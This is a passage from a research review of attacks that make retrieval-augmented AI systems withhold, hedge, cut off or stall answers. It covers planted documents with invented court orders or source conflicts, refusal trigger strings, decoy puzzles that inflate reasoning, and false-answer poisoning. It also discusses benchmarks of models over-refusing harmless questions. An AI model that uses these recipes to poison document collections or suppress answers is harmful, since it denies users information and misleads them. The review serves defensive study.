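The number of such questions might be large. The percentages for documents built on Gemini are consistent with a set of 67 questions, and those for Claude with a set of 62. If both sets began with 100 questions and went through the usual selection, about a third of Gemini's clean answers and 38% of Claude's scored below 4.0. Much of the transfer rate on Claude could then come from its ordinary caution. But the sets may be small simply because the researchers had limited access to commercial models. The right-hand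 column is less likely to have this problem because it seems to include only questions that the target itself had answered well.

Three newer open models gave mixed results:

| Model | NQ | FiQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 84% | 100% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 75% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 77% | 41% |

Llama-3-8B was about as vulnerable as the older models. The two Qwen models gave soft failures on only about half of the NQ questions, even though both are small. Hard failures affected less than 3% of the NQ questions on each model, so they don't make up the difference. Either the Qwen models are better at weighing an invented dispute against the genuine documents, or they are more willing to answer despite it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to safety training, but the Qwen models also went through such training, so that training alone doesn't determine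 how vulnerable a model is.

None of the models tested was among the strongest even when the study appeared in 2026, and no independent group seems to have repeated the experiments. There is good evidence that DEJA works on older models, but its success rate on current ones is unknown.

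## Documents that cut off or stall the system

A planted document can prevent an answer without causing the model to withhold one. It may trigger a fixed software rule that ends the reply, or give the model so much extra work that the system times out.

### Text that ends a reply early

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of such attacks in *Not what you've signed up for*. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 search assistant, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. They hid instructions in pages on their own computers so that no other user would come across them.

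In one attack, which they call muting, Greshake and colleagues used the special marker that signals the end of a text to a language model. Twitter users had noticed that Bing Chat couldn't repeat this marker or finish a sentence containing it. The researchers therefore planted an instruction to start every sentence with the marker, and Bing Chat often returned its search results as links with no text.

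Muting is still prompt injection in the narrow sense, because the model has to follow the planted instruction. To do so, the model only has to write the marker, which cuts off the reply; it doesn't have to refuse.

A simple instruction not to use the search function often worked too, though not consistently. In another test, the researchers made Bing Chat garble its search queries, which returned useless results. Bing Chat then sometimes made up an answer and cited an unrelated page, which for the user is closer to a planted falsehood than to a blocked question.

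Greshake and colleagues used sample conversations to show that these attacks were possible in 2023, but they didn't measure how often the attacks succeeded.

### Names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that typing the name "David Mayer" anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced an error message and closed the chat, according to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*. The names of two law professors had the same effect.

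An Ars Technica report, copied in the AI Incident Database, attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that checked the model's output before the user saw it, rather than to a refusal by the model. Benj Edwards, who wrote the report, dated the filter to April 2023 in a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was the whistleblower, as TechSpot explains, and he threatened to sue. Techdirt's article treated the explanation as speculation, and OpenAI didn't give one at the time.

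Someone other than the user could also set off the filter. The Ars Technica report *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* describes a test in which Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put the name in faint lettering inside an image of a maths equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image, and a user who hadn't noticed the lettering would not have known why.

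A retrieved page could presumably have done the same if the model repeated the name in its reply. Suppose someone asks who stood in a local election, and a planted page adds a blocked name to the list of candidates. The filter would stop the reply as soon as the model wrote that name. But if the model left the name out, it would answer normally, so the attack might fail.

OpenAI removed the block on "David Mayer" within days. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still caused errors. It is unclear whether they do today.

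### A test string that made Claude refuse

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, included a fixed string that made the company's Claude models refuse. Developers need a reliable way to trigger a refusal so they can test how their software handles it.

Nick Frichette pointed out on the website Hacking the Cloud that an attacker could force refusals by getting the string into any part of the model's prompt, including parts the user didn't write. From Claude 4 onwards, these refusals came without an explanatory message, so an application that wasn't built to handle them might have shown the user a blank reply.

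aphyr, in *Blocking Claude*, put the string on web pages and found that Claude ended conversations in which it read them. The method had limits. The string had no effect in some parts of a page's code, and Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of downloading it again. A string added to an existing page might therefore have done nothing for some time.

clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, describes a case outside a test. The post, written in the voice of an AI agent, recounts how someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, where editors leave each other messages. Every scheduled session that fetched the page then ended. This is one blog's account, but it fits aphyr's results.

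Anthropic tells developers to remove the part of the conversation that triggered a refusal or clear the history, because Claude will otherwise keep refusing. A page with this string could therefore block everything the user asks afterwards in the same conversation, whereas a TabooRAG document blocks one question.

Frichette has since marked his page as deprecated and keeps it for historical purposes. In *Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String*, zabuqasem says the behaviour has been patched. The string has therefore probably stopped working, although clawtom's account suggests it still worked in early March 2026.

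### Why any page can set off a fixed filter

A filter that looks for a fixed string doesn't consider who wrote it or why. Let $I$ be the operator's instructions, $q$ the question and $d_1$ to $d_k$ the retrieved documents. A filter on the model's input stops the reply whenever its string $t$ appears anywhere in the combined text

$$I \oplus q \oplus d_1 \oplus \dots \oplus d_k$$

The string has the same effect in $d_3$ as in $q$, so anyone who can write a document that the system retrieves can stop the reply.

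This removes the main difficulty of writing a blocker. The filter acts regardless of how the model interprets the evidence, so the genuine documents can't outweigh the string, and a more capable model is no harder to block. If the filter never fails, the attack success rate equals the retrieval rate, which is usually high for a document that contains a copy of the question.

But such an attack affects only systems that use the filter, and the provider can stop it for all of them by changing the filter. An operator can also search the corpus for a known string, which is much easier than finding a plausible fake court order.

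### Decoy problems that make a model reason for longer

Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat often timed out without answering when it encountered planted instructions to carry out long tasks in the background before replying.

Reasoning models have made this kind of attack easier to hide. They write many intermediate steps before the answer, and providers usually charge for these reasoning tokens without showing them to the user. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by inserting a decoy into text that the model reads. The decoy is an unrelated problem that takes many tokens to solve. The attack is meant to leave the model's answer to the user correct, because a wrong answer might draw attention to it.

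The attacker needs only black-box access to the target or to a similar model:

1. The attacker chooses a type of problem that makes models reason at length.
2. A language model writes new versions of the problem, using the most effective ones so far as examples.
3. The attacker adds a plausible reason for solving the problem and for leaving it out of the answer.
4. The attacker inserts the result into a web page or another source that the target is likely to read.

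Problems that are easier for people can make better decoys. A Sudoku puzzle took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens across three models, while a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models spend longest on problems with many small steps that they can check and redo. Most of their experiments used Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of repeated choices with rewards.

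The number of tokens varies between runs even for the same decoy $d$, so the search scores each decoy by an average:

$$Q(d) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log R(\hat{q}, d + \hat{z})\big]$$

$R$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and $\hat{q}$ and $\hat{z}$ are a stand-in question and document. The logarithm keeps one unusually long run from dominating the score.

In their largest test, Kumar and colleagues used a decoy that they could insert into any document. The table shows results for six of the nine models on 100 questions each from FreshQA and SQuAD, two sets of factual questions that come with Wikipedia text. Each cell gives the figures before and after the attack.

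| Model | FreshQA: reasoning tokens | FreshQA: accuracy | SQuAD: reasoning tokens | SQuAD: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 | 91% → 95% | 160 → 7,440 | 100% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 | 89% → 87% | 220 → 4,450 | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 | 84% → 80% | 150 → 2,940 | 100% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 | 76% → 72% | 160 → 6,120 | 97% → 97% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 | 78% → 83% | 140 → 2,870 | 97% → 98% |
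| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 | 60% → 60% | 260 → 3,490 | 99% → 98% |

The study's most striking figure, a 46-fold increase in o1's reasoning tokens on SQuAD, is partly due to the low starting point. The attack pushed o1 to a little over 7,000 tokens on both datasets, but SQuAD questions normally need very little reasoning. Longer reasoning also takes more time, but the table doesn't show how long users would wait.

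Accuracy mostly held up. The largest drop was on murder-mystery puzzles, where Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66%. If Kumar and colleagues divided their 150 puzzle questions evenly among three tasks, the drop amounts to only seven questions. DeepSeek-R1 gained ten points on another task, so much of the variation is probably due to chance.

Decoys written to fit a particular document had a stronger effect. With the search switched on, they increased reasoning 27.7-fold on GPT-5 and 23.3-fold on DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 86%, but DeepSeek-R1's fell from 90% to 80%. Some replies from both models mentioned the decoy, which could reveal the attack.

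Newer models were no more resistant. OpenAI's GPT-5 used 3,610 tokens under attack, compared with 2,180 for the older o3-mini, although both used about 560 without the attack. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 tokens under attack, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

### Getting the decoy retrieved

Kumar and colleagues inserted their decoys directly into the model's input, so they didn't test whether a retriever would choose them from a large collection. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) included the retrieval step in *CODE*. They planted one passage per question, and the retriever, Contriever, returned it every time.

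One attack plants a passage that contains a contradiction instead of a separate puzzle. The passage makes a general claim about how many of its statements are true, then gives evidence that can't fit that claim. The model repeatedly tries to reconcile the two. On questions with numerical answers, five commercial models used between 5.3 and 24.7 times as many reasoning tokens as they did without the passage. Qwen-Plus went from 2,252 to 55,665 tokens per question on HotpotQA.

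DEJA also relies on made-up conflicts between sources, but its goal is an inconclusive answer. In *CODE*, the models cost much more to run after the attack but answered more accurately, with GPT-5.1 rising from 72% to 81% on HotpotQA. Accuracy probably rose because one of the planted statements contains the reference answer.

### Agents that search in several steps

An agent, a model that plans and carries out a series of actions, can waste time on extra steps as well as on longer reasoning. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) planted text that leads an agent to open a page containing a demanding problem. The page also affects later steps, because the agent rereads its task history before each one. Reasoning tokens rose up to tenfold and delays by a similar factor, while accuracy stayed close to normal.

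The study treats an early refusal or failure as a successful defence because it stops the agent from using more resources, but the same refusal would also achieve the goal of someone trying to suppress an answer.

Other recent studies of agents assume a more powerful attacker. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the attacker controls the retriever. At the strongest setting, searches took 78% to 88% more rounds and replies took 80% to 126% longer. F1, which measures an answer's overlap with the correct one, fell by 24 to 29 points. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) uses a malicious tool to stretch agents' runs to between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens. The attack also roughly halved the speed at which the system handled other users' requests.

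*DeepStress* (2026) found that GPT-based agents generally searched more when the documents were of poor quality, especially at higher reasoning settings. A sudden rise in searches may therefore be caused by poor documents in the collection rather than by an attacker.

### When a slowdown becomes a block

A correct answer still counts if it arrives late, so a slowdown blocks a question only if the system reaches a time or token limit before answering.

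Suppose an operator allows 8,000 tokens per reply, including reasoning, and a typical question needs 500 tokens of reasoning and 100 for the answer. If a decoy makes the reasoning ten times as long, the total is 5,100 tokens, and the user gets the answer late. If it makes the reasoning twenty times as long, the model would need 10,000 tokens before starting the answer, so the system cuts it off at 8,000 and the user gets no answer.

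In general, if the attack multiplies the reasoning $r$ by $m$, the answer takes $a$ tokens and the limit is $B$, the full answer doesn't arrive when

$$m r + a > B$$

In the invented case, that happens once $m$ exceeds 15.8. Suppose the operator also stops every reply after 30 seconds, and the model writes 100 tokens per second. The effective limit is then 3,000 tokens, so any increase above 5.8-fold prevents a complete answer. A tighter limit saves money on each attacked question but makes it easier for an attacker to block an answer.

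Token limits can leave users without a result even when nobody is attacking the system. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their own abilities into cheaper tools, and 21 of 60 runs reached the token limit. Eight of those runs ended without the required output, although the agents could track their budgets and knew the run would end at the limit. The other 13 had delivered something before the cut-off.

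An attack's average slowdown is a poor guide to how many questions it would block. In *CODE*, GPT-5.1's token use on HotpotQA rose about 7.5-fold on average, but it rose more than tenfold on 51% of the questions. If the operator had limited each question to ten times its usual reasoning, and the model had reasoned in the same way, about half of the questions would have gone unanswered. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure would have been 94%.

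## How blocking differs from planting a false answer

Early research on poisoned document collections mostly concerned attackers who want a system to give a particular wrong answer. One example is PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues. Shafran and colleagues adapted one of their own methods from it.

Security researchers use two terms to distinguish this aim from blocking. Integrity means that information is correct and nobody has tampered with it. Availability means that a system serves its users when they need it. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) describe an attack that plants a wrong answer. They call it a targeted integrity attack and do not study attacks on availability. Li and colleagues make the same distinction, but their attacker wants a refusal and has no wrong answer to promote.

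Blocking and planting a false answer both involve tampering with the collection, so the terms distinguish them by what happens to the answer. Blocking is also an unusual attack on availability, because the service keeps working for every other question.

### What each attacker needs

Zhurekbay and colleagues give the example of a question about how many episodes season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has. The correct answer is 23, and their attacker wants the system to answer 24. The model has to give that number even though other documents in the prompt may contain the right one. Someone who wants to block the question doesn't have to promote a number, because the attack works if the model replies that it doesn't know or can't discuss the subject. A reply that sources disagree is enough for a soft failure.

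Blocking should be easier than planting a false answer, mainly because the attacker only has to create enough doubt or apparent risk to keep the model from committing to an answer. To plant a false answer, the attacker has to make the false claim more convincing to the model than the genuine evidence. Suppose the correct answer is 23 and the model rates 23 and 24 as equally likely. An attacker who wants the model to answer 24 has about an even chance at best, but that uncertainty may already be enough to stop the model from answering.

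An attacker can write a blocker knowing only the question, while a DenialRAG passage also requires the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. This makes blockers useful to someone who wants to suppress a record they haven't seen.

A reason to refuse needn't concern the question itself, so one text can make the model refuse several questions, as in MutedRAG, whereas a false claim about the number of episodes in a series answers only one.

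The number of documents used to be another difference. PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question, which can fill the whole context when a system retrieves five documents. Some newer attacks use only one. AuthChain, which Zhiyuan Chang and colleagues published in 2025, supports the wrong answer with made-up experts and institutions. Zhurekbay and colleagues also tried PoisonedRAG with one passage, and it produced the wrong answer for 25% to 73% of questions, depending on the model and dataset.

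### What the success rates show

Li and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG and AuthChain on nine models, trying to cause either a wrong answer or a refusal. For the refusal versions, they kept each method's procedure but replaced the wrong answer with a sentence declining to encourage harmful content. The table gives the average success rates on MS-MARCO across the nine models.

| Attack | Passages per question | Wrong answer | Refusal |
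|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 53.4% | 31.6% |
| AuthChain | 1 | 15.1% | 34.8% |

Blocking was easier with AuthChain and harder with PoisonedRAG. TabooRAG's blocking rate averaged 57.5% on the same questions, only about four percentage points above PoisonedRAG's rate for wrong answers, but TabooRAG needed one document instead of five.

Results on the other datasets are inconclusive. On NQ, PoisonedRAG produced the wrong answer for more than 55% of questions on at least five of the nine models, while its refusal version succeeded on at most 51.4% of questions on any model. On HotpotQA, AuthChain produced the wrong answer for more than half of questions on at least seven models, and its refusal version averaged 57.2%, so blocking had no clear advantage there.

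Li and colleagues caution that the two goals are not directly comparable, because one requires a specific wrong answer and the other accepts any refusal. The refusal versions may also be at a disadvantage, because AuthChain is meant to make a false fact look well supported and is an awkward way to make a refusal look like the answer to a factual question.

AuthChain's low rate of wrong answers is also doubtful. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that AuthChain averaged 53.6% on MS-MARCO across eight models and reached 57% on GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, but AuthChain didn't exceed 17.5% on any of their nine models. The two studies used different questions and versions of the Contriever retriever, and they may have scored replies differently, but it isn't clear that this could explain such a large gap. If the higher figures are closer to the truth, AuthChain is better at planting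 false answers than at blocking.

GPT-5.2 is the only model that both studies tested, so it allows a rough comparison of attacks that each plant a single document. The first five attacks in the table aim for a wrong answer (figures from Zhurekbay and colleagues), and the last two aim for a refusal (figures from Li and colleagues).

| Attack | Goal | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
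| PoisonedRAG, one passage | Wrong answer | 55% | 40% | 66% |
| AuthChain | Wrong answer | 60% | 57% | 72% |
| DenialRAG | Wrong answer | 69% | 62% | 77% |
| CorruptRAG | Wrong answer | 82% | 80% | 91% |
| Direct injection | Wrong answer | 92% | 91% | 99% |
| SafeRAG warning | Refusal | 25.0% | 8.5% | 87.7% |
| TabooRAG | Refusal | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |

CorruptRAG presents the true answer as out of date, and the direct injection words the wrong answer as an instruction. The direct injection had a higher success rate than TabooRAG on all three datasets, and CorruptRAG did on two.

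These rates probably overstate how often false answers succeed, because Zhurekbay and colleagues count a success whenever the wrong answer appears anywhere in the reply. Dahal and Xiong found the same flaw in similar tests. Even so, the results don't support the idea that blocking GPT-5.2 is generally easier than misleading it.

A planted falsehood can also take little computation to prepare. Li and colleagues counted three model calls and about 1,000 tokens per question for PoisonedRAG, compared with nine calls for TabooRAG and none for MutedRAG or the SafeRAG warning. DenialRAG normally takes two calls. The attacker checks only that the passage contains the wrong answer and a denial of the right one, and doesn't have to test it on a surrogate.

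Blocking isn't clearly easier than planting a false answer, probably in part because the model's task is to answer the question. A false answer lets the model complete that task, while a blocker has to make it fail to do so. Creating doubt may take less evidence than establishing a falsehood, but the model's tendency to answer makes blocking harder.

### When doubt is not enough

In another comparison, Suo and colleagues used both MutedRAG and PoisonedRAG to try to make the model refuse, planting one text per question for each attack. MutedRAG succeeded on 79.3% of HotpotQA questions with GPT-4, and PoisonedRAG on 1.6%. Because neither attack aimed for a false answer, the gap doesn't show whether blocking works better than planting one.

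MutedRAG did better than PoisonedRAG on all eight models and all three datasets, though its lead varied widely. On NQ with Vicuna 33B, MutedRAG reached 32.5% and PoisonedRAG 32.1%. The gap also narrowed when Suo and colleagues used white-box access to the retriever and planted fewer texts, with the same number for each attack. In that setting, MutedRAG blocked 78.9% of questions on HotpotQA with GPT-4, and PoisonedRAG blocked 15.5%.

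The PoisonedRAG passages in this test were at most 30 words long, and the published examples claim that the requested fact isn't available. Such a claim is easy to reject when another document in the prompt contains the fact. GPT-4 apparently detected the contradiction more often than the weaker models did.

This explanation fits what happened when Li and colleagues added every missing answer document to the prompt. On NQ with GPT-5.2, the success rate of PoisonedRAG's refusal version fell from 42.8% to 3.7%, or about four questions out of 108. Its average over the nine models fell from 43.7% to 7.7%. Its five passages had evidently blocked answers mainly by pushing the genuine documents out of the prompt. The average for AuthChain's refusal version, which takes up only one place, fell much less, from 31.1% to 21.6%. TabooRAG's success rate on GPT-5.2 hardly changed.

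TabooRAG probably held up because its claims are compatible with the right answer. An invented court order doesn't contradict a document that states the protected name, so the model can accept both and still withhold the name. But a passage that gives the number of episodes as 24 contradicts one that gives 23, and so does a claim that nobody knows the number. The argument that a block needn't displace the truth therefore applies better to claims that answering is forbidden than to claims that answering is impossible.

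A planted false answer can also work when the prompt contains genuine documents. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested DenialRAG on NQ with up to 19 clean passages in the prompt. With 19 clean passages instead of none, the attack's success rate rose from 87% to 93% on Mistral 7B and fell only from 86% to 83% on Llama-3.1 8B. Both models are small and older, so a stronger model might make better use of the extra evidence.

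### DenialRAG: naming the true answer and rejecting it

Attackers who plant falsehoods have usually avoided mentioning the correct answer, because that might remind the model of what it learned in training. Zhurekbay and colleagues instead use a passage of at most 100 words that gives the wrong answer, then names the right one and says why it is supposedly mistaken. In the *Chicago Fire* example, the passage attributes the correct figure, 23 episodes, to old summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode. It ends by citing production records for 24.

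The researchers tested which parts of the passage mattered by removing or changing them one at a time on four models. The full passage succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the three datasets. Removing the denial lowered this to 58.2%, the largest drop from any change. A single sentence rejecting the right answer, without the full explanation, still succeeded 70.7% of the time.

Much of DenialRAG's effect therefore comes from undermining the true answer, which is also how DEJA produces soft failures. Both attacks give the model conflicting claims, but a DenialRAG passage resolves the conflict in favour of the wrong answer, while a DEJA document leaves it open. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept the wrong answer in every version they tested, so they didn't test the denial alone. A model given only the denial might well hedge or abstain, in which case removing the wrong answer would make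 the passage a blocker.

Some replies would count as successes for both kinds of attack. Suppose the model replies that the season has 23 or 24 episodes, depending on the source. DenialRAG's scoring counts this as a planted falsehood because it contains the attacker's number. Since the reply doesn't settle the question, DEJA's judge would probably also class it as a soft failure.

DenialRAG was less effective on stronger models. Its average success rate was 83.5% on four cheaper models and 53.2% on four more advanced ones. CorruptRAG's fell by much less, from 76.5% to 64.7%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a direct denial gives a capable model a definite claim to check against its memory, whereas the model can't easily tell whether a fact has changed since its training. They found some support for this when they had models compare the passages with their own knowledge before answering.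 DenialRAG's success rate on NQ fell from 69% to 8% on GPT-5.2, but only from 89% to 77% on Mistral 7B.

An invented restriction should be hard to check for the same reason. A model may have learned someone's name in training, but it can't have learned whether a court issued an order last month. TabooRAG's documents normally include recent dates. When Li and colleagues removed them, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 75.0% to 67.6%, or by about eight questions, in a system that screened new documents for plausibility. Nearly all the documents passed the screening with or without dates, so the dates probably made the restriction more convincing to the model.

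When DenialRAG failed, the model may have given the right answer or no clear answer. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, although the second would have blocked the question. Similarly, an attack in *PURPOSE* that was meant to mislead a group of debating agents mainly made them hedge. Researchers could test the supposed advantage of blocking more directly by planting the same documents and counting how often the model gives the right answer, the attacker's answer or no answer. If creating doubt is easier than establishing a falsehood, many failed attempts to mislead should end in no answer.

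### What the user can check

A user who receives a wrong answer can check it against other sources. If the user finds that it is false and reports it, the operator can search the collection for the document that contains it. A reply of "I don't know" contains no claim about the subject, so the user has nothing to check.

The planted document behind that reply often does contain a false claim. In a TabooRAG document, the claim is about whether the question may be answered, and in a DEJA document, it is about whether the answer is settled. A moderator who read about an invented court order could check court records and find that it doesn't exist. Most users can't make that check because they see only the reply.

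Sometimes the model repeats the blocker document's false claim. If it says it can't name someone because of a court order, the user may believe the order is real. A soft failure can likewise convince people that experts disagree about a settled fact. In these cases the attack both blocks the answer and plants a falsehood, but the success rate measures only the blocking.

### Which does more harm

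Zhang and colleagues describe open refusals as easy to detect. On that view, blocking is the milder attack, because someone who gets no answer knows it and can look elsewhere, while someone who gets a convincing false answer has no reason to keep looking. If a model refuses to give the dose of a drug, a nurse can check the package leaflet in a few minutes, but a wrong number could injure the patient.

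But a jammed reply looks like the ordinary non-answers that Shafran and colleagues also got from clean systems, so the user can tell that the answer is missing but not that someone deliberately blocked it.

A user who gets no answer can also look elsewhere only if there is another source. Someone asking about a film can search the web, but a lawyer reviewing a hundred thousand internal files may have no practical alternative to the system.

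Some users will treat a missing answer as evidence. Suppose a purchasing manager asks whether a supplier has any recorded safety violations, and the supplier's blocker makes the system reply that it found no information. The manager may well conclude that there are none, which is the falsehood the supplier would have wanted to plant. Yet the supplier has made no claim about its safety record that somebody could later prove false.

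A false answer is probably worse when people will act on a specific fact immediately, as with the drug dose. Blocking can do just as much damage when the question is whether something happened or whether a record exists, because people can easily read "no information" as "no". The attack studies measured the models' replies, not what users did next, so they can't show how often people make that mistake.

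## Why models trained to be cautious can be blocked

Developers train language models to withhold an answer in certain situations, and operators often add instructions telling the models to do the same. Most blocker documents imitate one of these situations, so the model withholds its answer, which would be the right response if the document were true.

### Three habits

| Habit | What normally triggers it | Attacks that use it |
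|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | The documents seem not to contain the answer | Passages by GPT-4 claiming that the facts are hard to establish |
| Refusing | Answering seems dangerous, illegal or intrusive | MutedRAG, BadRAG, TabooRAG |
| Hedging | Sources seem to disagree | DEJA |

Some attacks fit more than one row. The SafeRAG warning combines a reason to abstain (the claim that the other documents are distorted) with an appeal to safety and an order to decline. Zhang and colleagues gave DEJA six ways to create doubt, and only one is to invent a conflict between sources. Another is to claim that the available information is incomplete or out of date, and a third is to invent a procedural rule such as a data embargo, much like a TabooRAG restriction.

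Optimised jamming is hard to classify. Shafran and colleagues aimed it at three different replies, but their search stopped as soon as the system's reply contained "I don't know", whichever reply they were aiming for. A search for a safety refusal could therefore end in an abstention, which may be one reason the three aims had similar success rates.

Plain orders to decline, as in *Phantom*, and strings that trigger a fixed filter don't rely on any of the three habits.

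### When an answer is worth the risk

A simple decision rule shows how doubt can stop a sensible model from answering. Suppose a right answer is worth $b$, a wrong one costs $c$, and no answer is worth nothing. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of answering is

$$pb - (1-p)c$$

This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one ($c = 4b$), the confidence threshold for answering is 0.8. If the genuine documents make the model 95% confident, answering is worth $0.75b$ on average. If a planted document lowers that confidence to 70%, answering is worth $-0.5b$, and the model does better to abstain. The other 30% can be spread over many possible answers, so the attacker doesn't have to make any false answer credible.

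The rule also implies that blocking an answer takes less evidence than planting a false one. Suppose the model is 95% confident in its answer, which means odds of 19 to 1. To block that answer, the planted document has to lower the odds to the threshold of 4 to 1, a shift by a factor of 4.75. If there is only one rival answer, it starts at odds of 1 to 19. The model would state it only at odds better than 4 to 1, which requires a shift by a factor of more than 76.

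Blocking loses this advantage if the penalty for a wrong answer is small. When $c = b$, the threshold is 0.5. With only one rival answer, shifting the odds by a factor of 19 makes them even, and any larger shift makes the model switch to the false answer, so there is no range in which it abstains. This may help explain why blocking GPT-5.2 wasn't generally easier than misleading it.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that current training and testing reward guessing. They compare models to students facing hard exam questions, who score better by guessing than by admitting they are unsure. In the terms used here, a test that gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one sets $c$ to zero, so the threshold is zero and a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt scoring that doesn't penalise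 uncertainty.

Human feedback can have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that raters often prefer confident, fluent replies, and that models learn this preference from the ratings. It also describes models as overestimating their chance of being right. This overconfidence would make them harder to block with a document that raises doubt, because the document would have to lower their confidence further before they abstained.

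These findings complicate the idea that developers simply train models to be cautious. They also suggest a trade-off in rewarding abstention more. Models would probably make up fewer facts, but the threshold for answering would rise, so less planted doubt would be enough to block a question.

An invented restriction works differently because it doesn't make the answer less credible. Suppose it adds a cost $h$ to any answer, right or wrong. The model should then answer only if

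$$p > \frac{c+h}{b+c}$$

With $c = 4b$ and $h = b$, the threshold is 1, so even complete certainty about the answer isn't enough. This fits the finding that TabooRAG still worked when Li and colleagues added all the genuine answer documents to the prompt. The model doesn't have to be sure the restriction is real, either. If it gives a 10% chance to a court order whose breach would do ten times as much harm as the answer does good, the expected harm is already $b$.

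Hedging fits the same formula. If a vague reply has a small value $g$ and carries no risk, $g$ replaces $h$. The model then gives a definite answer only above the new threshold and hedges below it, since a vague reply is worth more than no reply.

The rule describes what a sensible model would do, and real models may not follow it. The attack studies report models' replies but not changes in their confidence, so they don't show whether a blocked model had crossed such a threshold.

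### Harmless questions that models refuse

Models sometimes refuse harmless questions even without a planted document. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of over-refusal, defines it as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible. Its examples include questions that mention crime without asking for help committing one, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shop owner's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for.

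Researchers can find such questions automatically. *ORFuzz* (2025) used an evolutionary search, guided by a judge model trained on human labels, to build a set of 1,855 test cases. Ten models refused an average of 63.56% of them. This shows that such cases are plentiful, but it doesn't estimate how often models refuse ordinary questions, because the search was designed to find cases that cause refusals.

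*EVOREFUSE* (2025) ran a similar search for harmless instructions that look malicious. The instructions it found also caused high refusal rates on models not used in the search. This independently supports the idea that models share some triggers, since the test involved no retrieved documents.

Refusals caused by the surrounding text are a closer parallel to blocking, even when nobody wrote that text as an attack. According to Li and colleagues, *COVER*, a 2025 study by Sullutrone and colleagues, found that sensitive fragments in the context, such as passages from religious texts, could make models reject harmless requests.

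In ordinary over-refusal, such as refusing the Harry Potter question, a model misjudges a question it had enough information to judge. Under TabooRAG, the model's mistake is believing the planted document. For example, a model that withholds a name because the document cites a court order would be right to do so if the order existed. Training models not to overreact to alarming words might therefore do little against TabooRAG.

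### Safety scores and resistance to jamming

If caution makes models easier to jam, models with better safety scores should be more vulnerable. Shafran and colleagues compared their results with scores from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that covers toxicity, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness. Llama-2 7B, the model they found easiest to jam, also had the highest overall trust score of the 7B models they compared. They argue that resistance to jamming should count as a separate safety property because existing scores don't capture it.

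The comparison covers only three models, so even if trust scores had nothing to do with jamming, there would be a one-in-three chance that the highest-scoring model was also the easiest to jam. DecodingTrust also tested a different fine-tuned version of Mistral from the one in the jamming experiments.

Rankings on two other benchmarks also suggest that safer models are easier to jam, although Shafran and colleagues, who list these rankings, describe both benchmarks as uncorrelated with their results. Llama-2 7B ranks as the safest on ALERT, followed by Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, and their average jamming rates were 65%, 46% and 36%, respectively. The Llama models rank ahead of Mistral and Vicuna on SALAD-Bench, and the three Llama models were also the easiest of the six to jam (although the benchmark used Llama-3 and the jamming study used Llama-3.1). On a fourth benchmark, SafetyBench, however,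 Llama-2 7B ranks as less safe than Vicuna 7B in some of the tests.

These rankings add little independent evidence because they mostly cover the same few models. The Llama models also share features other than their safety training, and any of those could make them easier to jam.

A model's general reluctance to answer doesn't seem to explain how easily it can be jammed. With clean documents, Llama-2 7B left 18.5% of questions unanswered, Vicuna 7B 17% and Mistral 20%, averaged over the two collections and two embedding models. Mistral was the hardest to jam even though it abstained slightly more often than the other two. Llama-3.1 left about 40% unanswered, yet it was somewhat harder to jam than Llama-2 7B.

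The results weakly suggest that safety training played a part. On Llama-2 7B, blockers designed to trigger a safety refusal jammed 67% of questions on average, compared with 61% for those designed to make the model say it lacked information. On Mistral, the order was reversed, at 36% and 40%. But Llama-2 7B also failed on more than a fifth of questions when the planted text was just the question and a row of punctuation marks. Nothing in that text suggests danger, so the model may be vulnerable partly because odd input easily disrupts it.

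### Do different models refuse for the same reasons?

Li and colleagues attribute TabooRAG's success across models to alignment homogeneity. To test this explanation, they examined the internals of some of the models and compared which questions each model failed to answer.

A language model represents its input as vectors at each layer. Earlier research found a direction among these vectors that is associated with refusing. Li and colleagues estimated this direction in five open models by comparing the average vector for inputs that a model tended to refuse with the average for inputs that it tended to answer. If $a_x$ is the vector for a new input $x$, $\bar{a}_0$ the average for neutral inputs and $v$ the refusal direction, then the projection

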